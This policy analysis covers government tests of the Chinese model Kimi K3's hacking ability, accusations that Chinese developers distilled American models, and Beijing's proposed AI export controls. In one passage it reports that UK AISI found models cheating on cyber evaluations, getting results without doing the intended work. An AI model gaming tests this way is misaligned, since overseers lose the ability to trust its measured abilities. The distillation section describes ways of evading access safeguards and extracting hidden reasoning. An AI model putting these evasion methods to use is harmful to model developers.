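K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to establish that its true success rate is about 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate were 45%, K3 would still have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding no more than once in ten attempts. If it were 0.3%, K3 would have a similar chance of succeeding at least once. Statisticians usually treat any rate between two such limits as compatible with the result.

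The true success rate within that range matters a great deal if an attacker can keep trying. Over 20 attempts, a model with a 0.3% success rate has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 10% success rate the chance is 88%, and at 45% it is close to certain.

The count of completed runs doesn't clearly separate K3 from the American models either. By the same method, six successes in ten attempts give an interval of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with K3's. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses the failed attempts. The finding that K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution is much firmer than its one success on the network, because it comes from 41 tasks. If each task is treated as an independent trial, the interval for zero successes in 41 has an upper limit of about 9%, far below the American models' 49%.

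The single success calls for caution for other reasons too. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* concludes that K3 can finish the course under test conditions, which is little evidence of how reliably it could attack real companies. Two days before the joint report, UK AISI also announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, meaning models sometimes got a result without doing the intended work. The institutes don't say whether they checked K3's completed run for this.

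K3 might also do better than it did in the test. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing a model can use changes its measured ability, and a determined attacker could use more than 100 million tokens.

### American models without their safeguards

The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, as CAISI had done when it tested GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the tests could measure something close to the full ability of both K3 and the American models.

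The comparison is less useful for judging the capabilities available to hackers. If the safeguards on a public American model stopped it from starting an ExploitBench task, it would score zero on that task, while K3 would make some progress. Skilled attackers get around some safeguards, however. The practical gap between K3 and the public American models is probably smaller than 44 points, but the institutes published no results with safeguards on, so readers can't calculate it from their report.

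### What downloaded weights add

Downloaded weights don't change, so another government can repeat the test on the same model months later, whereas Moonshot could have changed the hosted version by then. With 100 attempts instead of ten, a 10% success rate would have a confidence interval of about 5% to 18%, which is narrow enough to be somewhat useful to a cyber agency.

Testers who have the weights can also make the changes attackers will make, such as stripping out refusals or training the model further on hacking. A hosted test measures the model as its developer serves it, so it can't show how dangerous the model becomes after someone modifies it. This limitation matters more for K3's skills than for its refusals, which were already weak.

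A government that runs the weights on its own machines can also use its secret tests without revealing them to the developer. It can examine the model's internal workings too, which some of UK AISI's research requires.

A state can afford to test K3. The model's weights would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, and a working system would need more chips. A ministry without such machines could use one of the American hosting companies that offered K3 from the day its weights were released. Moonshot would not see the ministry's questions, but the hosting company might.

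As of late October, AISI's list of publications contains no test of K3's downloaded weights, though the institute may have done one and kept the results private. Moonshot has replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro. The company says the new model did better on an internal hacking test even though it had removed cyber material from the model's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified the results. If the claim is right, the July report underestimates what people can now download from Moonshot, and no government appears to have published anything newer.

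### UK AISI's study of open-weight models

UK AISI had already measured how far Chinese open-weight models trailed in hacking. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was its first public analysis of that lag. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 had put open models in general four to eight months behind closed ones, but that figure came from other organisations' data.

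The institute's method is simpler than CAISI's. It took the score of an open-weight model, looked for a leading closed model with a similar score, and counted the months between their releases. It gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 short tasks, which range from problems for a technically minded beginner to those for an expert with over ten years' experience. It also used the simulated network.

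| Open-weight model | Closest match on the short tasks | Closest match on the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The institute summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4. V4 did worse on the network attack than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking, so its lag there was longer than seven months. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

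The match at expert level, where the danger to defenders is greatest, is based on only eight of the 70 tasks. The earlier figure of six to ten months comes from internal tests that the institute hasn't published in detail, so outsiders can't verify that the gap has narrowed.

The study also found that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. An attacker willing to accept a weaker model could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts wouldn't help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

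The institute warned readers not to draw conclusions about abilities other than hacking. It also said the result could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from before those advances. If the advances prove hard to copy, the lag could grow again, and K3's results a few days later are consistent with that. But the institute thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had not tried to get the best performance out of them.

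Later coverage left out some of this. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) limited the claim to cyber in its first sentence but not in its headline. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* on 20 July that the gap was shrinking, under the line "The cyber-eschaton cometh". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.

### The reaction in July 2026

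Investors reacted to K3 within a day, compared with a week for DeepSeek's R1. *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026) reports that share prices fell by more than 6% in Taiwan and 4% in Japan on 17 July. The American reaction was mild, with the Nasdaq closing 1.4% lower and Nvidia losing just over 2%, according to *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (CNN Newsource, 2026). Nvidia had fallen about 17% in a day in response to R1.

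K3 wasn't the only cause. Chip shares had been falling since late June, Alphabet was reportedly delaying a major model, and American attacks in Iran had pushed up the price of oil. Investors remembered that the market had recovered quickly from the DeepSeek shock and that technology companies had kept building data centres. K3's pricing also made it less of a threat to those companies, since Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, without the deep discounts of its earlier models.

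Within a day of its release, K3 led a public, vote-based ranking of models' ability to build websites, and it was third on Artificial Analysis's general index. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called the release "concerning". He blamed state regulation, American limits on data centres and proposals to require approval of advanced models before release. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported on 20 July that analysts thought the model could narrow the American lead to "weeks".

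Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy and a former Trump adviser, had not expected the Chinese state to keep allowing companies to release such good models openly, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). He suggested that the administration could discourage American companies from using Chinese models by creating regulatory uncertainty about them. Sacks called that "completely unacceptable", and Ball later said he had meant it as a prediction, not a recommendation.

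In January 2025 people in Washington were asking what DeepSeek was. By July 2026 they already knew about Moonshot, whose earlier model CAISI had tested in December, and were arguing about what to do. In the first week they relied mostly on public rankings and Moonshot's own scores. The joint report then showed that a model close to the best at building websites could be far behind at breaking into a browser, so people who had taken "weeks" as a measure of Chinese hacking ability had misjudged it.

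### Were officials better informed?

Officials had better information about released models, and had it sooner. R1 had been public for 253 days when CAISI published its results, while K3 had been public for seven. Two government studies of earlier Chinese models also came out in the days around K3's release, so officials had recent results to compare it with. Cyber defenders could also read an official assessment of K3 before attackers could download it.

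That last advantage depended on Moonshot waiting to release the weights, a delay the institutes can't impose. DeepSeek had released R1's weights on the day it launched the model. If Moonshot had done the same, the report would still have come out about three weeks sooner than CAISI's usual ones, but a week after attackers could download the model.

American officials had stopped overlooking strong Chinese models, but there is no public sign that they or officials elsewhere knew how good K3 would be before the public found out on 16 July. The joint report covers only hacking, so a minister who wanted to know on 23 July about K3's chips, training, political censorship or usefulness for making biological weapons had to rely on Moonshot. It is not known whether ministers in either country used the report.

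### What Britain contributed

The joint report doesn't say which institute did which part. The clearest British contribution is the simulated network, along with UK AISI's earlier results from testing other models on it. ExploitBench was public, and the chart followed CAISI's method. Without the British simulation, the report would have had only one test and no evidence on whether K3 could carry out a long attack from start to finish.

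UK AISI also had more money and steadier leadership than CAISI, which lost another director that month. UK AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, and it kept publishing in the autumn after CAISI had stopped. Nothing suggests that Britain knew anything about Moonshot that the US government didn't. Britain contributed testing capacity and perhaps some credibility, because a finding that American models lead is easier to believe when an institute outside the US government endorses it.

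In return, the partnership let Britain compare K3 with the best American models without their safeguards. Any ally could have paid to use K3 on 16 July, but few could have made that comparison. Other allies may find it easier to reuse the British half of the test. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's safety institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperating on AI security. Australia or Germany could ask for the network simulation and run it on K3's weights. This would also provide a repeat test, which neither Britain nor the United States has published.

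## Reports that Chinese developers copied American models

The joint test of Kimi K3 measured the model's capabilities but did not examine how Moonshot had trained it. On 8 September 2026, less than two months after K3's release, three American agencies claimed that Moonshot had trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude. They accused five other Chinese developers of similar copying. Most of the evidence governments have of such copying starts out in the customer records of American companies.

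### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. A developer writes thousands of questions in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, for instance by running the code to check that it works, and trains the student to imitate the rest. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

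A model learns more from another model's reasoning steps than from its answers alone, so American companies try to keep their models' full reasoning private. Copiers get around this by asking the American model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. They can also have it grade answers, then use the grades to reward their own model during trial-and-error training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme.

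Developers routinely use this technique to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The Chinese developers are accused of taking American models' answers without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to build competing ones.

### Who holds the evidence

According to Anthropic, Chinese developers get around these limits by buying access from resellers, which spread the requests over large pools of fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to hide it.

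Account activity can still reveal copying. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), accounts used for copying may run day and night, and new subscriptions may reach their maximum usage almost at once. Anthropic also looks for accounts that share payment methods or send thousands of nearly identical prompts. It links accounts to a particular company using internet addresses and the technical information sent with each request. Anthropic says it used this data to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that the data also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

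Only the copied company can put most of these traces together. A cloud provider or reseller sees only its own share of the traffic, and the Chinese developer has little reason to publish what it trained on. The finished model is weak evidence, because a model that writes like Claude or even calls itself Claude could have learned to do so from the many web pages that contain chatbots' answers. An ally that has downloaded a Chinese model therefore can't establish where the model's training data came from.

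The same records can reveal what a Chinese developer is working on. Anthropic noticed the Shanghai company MiniMax copying Claude before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Allied governments have very few sources on unreleased Chinese models, and a private American company owns these records.

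### From OpenAI's suspicion to Anthropic's letter

At the end of January 2025, during the shock over R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data in autumn 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published any records.

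DeepSeek gave its fullest answer nearly eight months later, to the referees of its *Nature* paper. It denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's article on the paper. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, which would include some AI-generated text. The denial does not rule out that DeepSeek used other kinds of answers, or answers from other companies' models.

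In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. That month Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1% of the total.

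Anthropic said it published the post to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post describes the methods and gives an approximate example prompt, but contains no logs, internet addresses or account names. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these, since they could expose other customers or help copiers avoid detection. None of the three Chinese companies had replied when TechInformed covered the claims.

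The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, in a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He wrote that the government had information about the campaigns and would share it with American AI companies. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

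Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the company also told White House officials. American officials heard about the campaign within days of its end, and the public learned of it because Reuters and Bloomberg saw the letter. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Euronext's news provider.

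### Two reports in three days

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), in the form of a cybersecurity advisory. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that copying formed "the core" of these companies' strategy and took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that awareness is a weaker claim than direction. According to Reuters, Chinese policy documents encourage distillation in industry but do not tell companies to copy American models.

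The agencies listed the American models that the companies had allegedly copied and described how the companies hid their traffic. The agencies didn't show how they knew which company had copied which model. They wrote that DeepSeek had copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the period they gave.

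They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of copied data. But they did not estimate that cost, and the data may not have cost much. A billion tokens of output would cost $50,000 at the price Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives for Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. A developer that copies another company's model saves far more than that by not having to develop the model's abilities itself.

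Anthropic published new figures two days after the advisory, in a wider report on misuse of Claude. It accused Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The September figures below are from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges in Anthropic's February post | Exchanges in Anthropic's September report |
|---|---|---|
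| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million, June and July 2026 |

Anthropic may also have become better at finding copying, so the figures don't establish that it grew this fast. Such counts are also hard to compare. For Alibaba, the September report covers a period that overlaps with the June letter's by five weeks, but it has five times as many exchanges from about a seventh as many accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 1,150 in the letter. Anthropic may have counted different groups of accounts. According to Exame, it had linked the 3,500 accounts in the September report through a fixed prompt they all used.

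Anthropic and the agencies may also disagree about K3. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before moving to an easier target. If that was the one case, Anthropic's report contains no example of Moonshot copying Fable. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic left out.

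The two reports may not be independent confirmation of each other. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities, so the agencies may have based part of the advisory on Anthropic's records. The NSA may also have collected evidence in China, but it did not disclose any.

### Customers who were talking to Claude

Anthropic also claimed in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

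If this is true, a government that tests a hosted Chinese model may sometimes be testing Claude. DeepSeek allegedly picked out requests that came through Anthropic's programming tools, so the risk could depend on the software a tester uses. Nothing suggests that this affected the joint test of K3, whose hacking scores were far below those of the best American models. But the possibility is another reason to repeat tests on downloaded weights.

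The relayed questions also gave Anthropic an unexpected view of Chinese users, including information that an intelligence agency would normally have to work hard to get. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably linked to China's armed forces, asked Kimi whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally.

### How the accused replied

None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to The Next Web, and Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's design, not from distillation.

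China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* said the advisory contained no evidence.

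The complaint is partly fair, because readers of the advisory have to take its attribution on trust. But the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. In private, Chinese officials seem to have accepted that some copying might be wrong. A US official told Reuters that at a meeting with the Americans in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no commitments. Another Reuters source said Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

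### How much of the progress is copied?

Cutting off access to American models should leave Chinese models further behind if copying explains most of China's recent progress. But if copying explains little of it, governments that blame copying will underestimate Chinese research and be surprised again.

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. The reported volumes are large enough to matter. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that training smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with its own models made them much better at reasoning. Anthropic counted 15 times that many exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude in two weeks of July 2026. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much DeepSeek benefited, since some were probably duplicates, failures or ordinary customers' questions.

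Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The best public evidence for their view is again R1. DeepSeek published a method that doesn't require a teacher model's answers, in which a model tries problems with checkable answers and receives a reward when it gets them right. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told the journal's reporter that he couldn't be certain about R1's training data. But he thought, based on other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method, that it was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

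This shows that DeepSeek could have built R1's reasoning without copying, but not that it did. It also provides little evidence about the programming and agent skills that Anthropic thinks copiers now want most. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, but only the Chinese developers could do this with their own flagship models. ChinaTalk's estimate that the lag would roughly double without American work to learn from is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement.

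Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. That would be true of a company that only copied, but one that copies to save time and also does its own research could still overtake the developer it copies from in some areas.

### What happened after American companies tightened their defences

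In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract reasoning from Claude. It also separated its models more strictly, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

The first reported effect came a month later. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect only on 19 November, so they are unlikely to be the main cause of the original delay. However, they could push the release into 2027, so the two effects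 will be hard to separate from now on.

The timing of Z.ai's releases is evidence against blaming the safeguards for the delay to its new flagship, GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects such defences mainly to slow updates to existing models, because copied answers are most useful in the later stages of training. New flagships depend more on computing power. But Z.ai released an update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was late. It may have collected the answers for GLM-5.4 before October, or GLM-5.5 may be hard to train because it is about four times as large.

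Other releases are no easier to interpret, because Moonshot and Alibaba had probably done much of the training for K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max before the new defences were in place. Models released in 2027 will be better evidence, especially if independent testers compare them with earlier models on tasks that developers don't know in advance.

### What allies can see

Only the three American agencies signed the September advisory. No allied agency appears to have made a separate public statement, and coverage by AP, AFP and The Next Web mentions none. In August 2025, by contrast, agencies from 12 other countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, joined the Americans in signing an advisory about Chinese hacking of telecommunications networks. Those countries could compare the warning with attacks on their own networks. In the distillation case, the victims and most of the records were American,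 so the allies may have had nothing to confirm, or Washington may not have asked them.

The advisory is unclassified and anyone may pass it on, so allied governments could read it at the same time as journalists. It recommends sharing information with "allied nations" but doesn't describe how. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with "relevant authorities", without naming them. An ally that wanted to check Anthropic's claims would need the underlying records. Anthropic could refuse to provide them, and the US government could classify them if it combined them with secret intelligence.

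Little is publicly known about what allies exchange on Chinese AI. The Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) routinely share signals intelligence. Some of their agencies have published joint advice on protecting AI training data, but none appears to have said publicly what they share about Chinese models. The EU, Japan and South Korea have agreements with Washington on protecting classified information. These agreements allow sharing but don't require it, and each recipient may need permission to pass on what it receives.

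An ally also has to consider why an American company is telling it about copying. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links the Alibaba accusation to investors' doubts about whether Anthropic can protect its lead as it prepares to sell shares. Anthropic also supports export controls, and argued in February that copying strengthens the case for them. This doesn't make its figures false, but an ally that hears only from the copied companies will learn more about Chinese developers' copying than about their research.

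Allies have some evidence of their own. Reuters based its investigation on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. Many of these are public, so an analyst who reads Chinese could search them too. Such documents are better evidence of open use of American models than of secret campaigns. Japan and Singapore could also look for the people or servers behind the thousands of Moonshot accounts that appeared to be there, though they may find only a reseller's equipment.

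The defences could distort allied testing. The agencies advised American companies to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers or send them to a weaker model without telling them. Like a copier, an institute that runs a large benchmark through an ordinary account sends thousands of repetitive requests at all hours. If a company mistook the institute for a copier, the American model would score too low and the Chinese lag would look smaller than it is. The institute could avoid this by registering its accounts with the company before the test.

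## Models and researchers kept from foreign view

Outsiders could check DeepSeek-V3's training figures because DeepSeek published them, and other governments can repeat CAISI's tests because Chinese developers put their models' weights online. No agreement obliges the developers to keep publishing either. Alibaba has published a great deal about some of its Qwen models and very little about others, so comparing them gives a fair idea of what governments would lose if Chinese companies published less.

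### What outsiders could establish about Qwen

Until August 2026, Alibaba gave away its smaller Qwen models but kept the largest line, Max, on its own servers. It released the Qwen3 models of 2025 with their weights and a technical report, in which it said it had trained them on 36 trillion tokens of text. The largest model in that release used 22 billion parameters per token, so the rule of thumb that outsiders applied to V3 gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

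Alibaba offered a hosted preview of Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026, soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and promised the weights "soon". It said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters and trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5, but gave no test scores, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. The finished hosted model followed in early August with results from Alibaba's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*. Alibaba released the weights late on 12 August under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. This was the first time anyone could download a Max model, according to ifeng's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026).

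Testers could now confirm the model's size and that it uses 95 billion parameters per token. But Alibaba did not disclose its training data or methods, according to unwire.hk's *阿里巴巴推手提電腦專用 AI 只需 17GB 記憶體 領先 Meta 模型 2.6 倍* (2026). Each training token takes about 6 × 95 billion = 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations, so the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if Alibaba used more than about 17.5 trillion tokens. With as much text as Qwen3, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office would have good reason to suspect that the model poses systemic risk, but it would have to ask Alibaba for the token count.

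The downloadable model also differs slightly from the one customers use. ifeng notes that Alibaba added features to the hosted version. On 2 September, three weeks after releasing the weights, Alibaba launched an upgraded hosted version with extra training for coding and office work, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). It is unclear whether Alibaba published weights for the upgrade. If it didn't, anyone who tested the download in September used an outdated model.

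Alibaba made a similar split with the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash. Diario TI's *Alibaba lleva a producción un modelo multimodal de pesos abiertos* explains that the commercial version is hosted, while the open weights are those of Flash-Next, the experimental model it is built on. Alibaba presented Flash-Next as a preview of the design planned for Qwen4. Engineers could therefore study parts of that design by the end of August, 11 weeks before Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without weights.

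| Model | Access | What outsiders could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 2025 | Weights and technical report | Design, repeatable scores, and training compute if Alibaba's token count is right |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Hosted only | How well it answered while Alibaba served it |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Weights and hosted version | Design and repeatable scores, but not training compute |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, August 2026 | Hosted version, with weights for its experimental base | Design of the base, and some of Qwen4's |
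| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Hosted only | How well it answers while Alibaba serves it |

### What Beijing has decided

Reports that Beijing might restrict such releases began in the summer. Three people told Reuters that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, Potkin (2026) wrote that the talks covered both closed and open models and that any limits might apply only to future ones. One of her sources said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the national security law. Neither the ministry nor the companies answered her questions.

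Part of this became an official proposal on 16 October. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled technology exports. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence. The public could comment until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal.

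Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, unpublished source code or training methods of a model that meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains them:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and Epoch AI puts the largest at roughly 2 × 10²⁵.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8-Max do.
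- It ranks among the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. The draft names no ranking body, so officials would have plenty of discretion.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reads the rule more narrowly, as applying only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the size and performance tests as enough for the rule to apply. The final wording will matter a lot, because under the narrow reading a developer could freely export even a very large model if it avoided such data.

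The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous technology from "non-state actors" and isn't targeting any country. Its spokesman told Xinhua that most AI technology would remain free to export, and that anything already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. Developers would automatically get licences for new open-source releases, almost as soon as they applied. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps and online services without a licence.

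This makes sense if the aim is to protect designs, since a customer who sends questions to a server can't copy the model behind it. But it restricts the kind of access from which allied testers learn most. Automatic licensing would reduce this effect considerably, if officials actually grant the licences automatically. The controls might also restrict technical reports, because the exemption covers what is already public, and a report on a new model may reveal training methods for the first time.

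A rule already in force since 16 October requires companies to register with the ministry before transferring the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the rule's scope is still unsettled. ChinaTalk noted that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at free downloads. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

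Registration hasn't ended large open releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November. Registration may, however, give the Chinese government early notice of such releases, which allied governments don't get. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max isn't good evidence that the new rules work, because Alibaba had withheld the weights of its Max models for most of their history and selling access is reason enough to do so again.

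### Limits on people

In late February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the United States would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. This was advice, not a ban, though people who went anyway had to report their plans and describe their meetings afterwards. Two weeks later The Information reported stricter rules at DeepSeek, where some employees could not travel freely and High-Flyer held their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and no published Chinese order appears to confirm either. It is unclear whether the same limits applied in late 2026.

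If the reports are right, foreigners lose access to information that technical reports usually leave out, such as which experiments failed and what the team plans to try next. Western and Chinese scientists still meet at organised dialogues, but the people who build China's strongest models are the most likely to stay in China.

Beijing has been more open about stopping foreigners from buying Chinese AI companies. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded startup that had moved to Singapore. In April 2026, according to Potkin, China's state planner ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion deal. The October registration requirement also covers any deal that puts Chinese technology under foreign control.

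### Why companies still publish

Chinese developers have strong reasons to keep releasing weights. ChinaTalk argues that openness won them trust, users abroad and recognition as real competitors to American labs, although it cost them revenue. By August, developers had published 151,448 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, 2.6 times the number for Meta's models, according to unwire.hk. Publishing also helps companies recruit engineers, who take pride in seeing others build on their work, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told 36Kr in 2024.

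The Chinese state also says it supports open-source AI. Two days after Potkin's report, the Foreign Ministry promoted open-source models as a way to lower costs for developing countries, according to People's Daily's *China will use AI conference to push inclusive, beneficial AI* (2026). Xinhua reported the Commerce Ministry's September statement that Chinese open-source models were available to companies everywhere, including American ones, but neither ministry promised that the best models would stay open.

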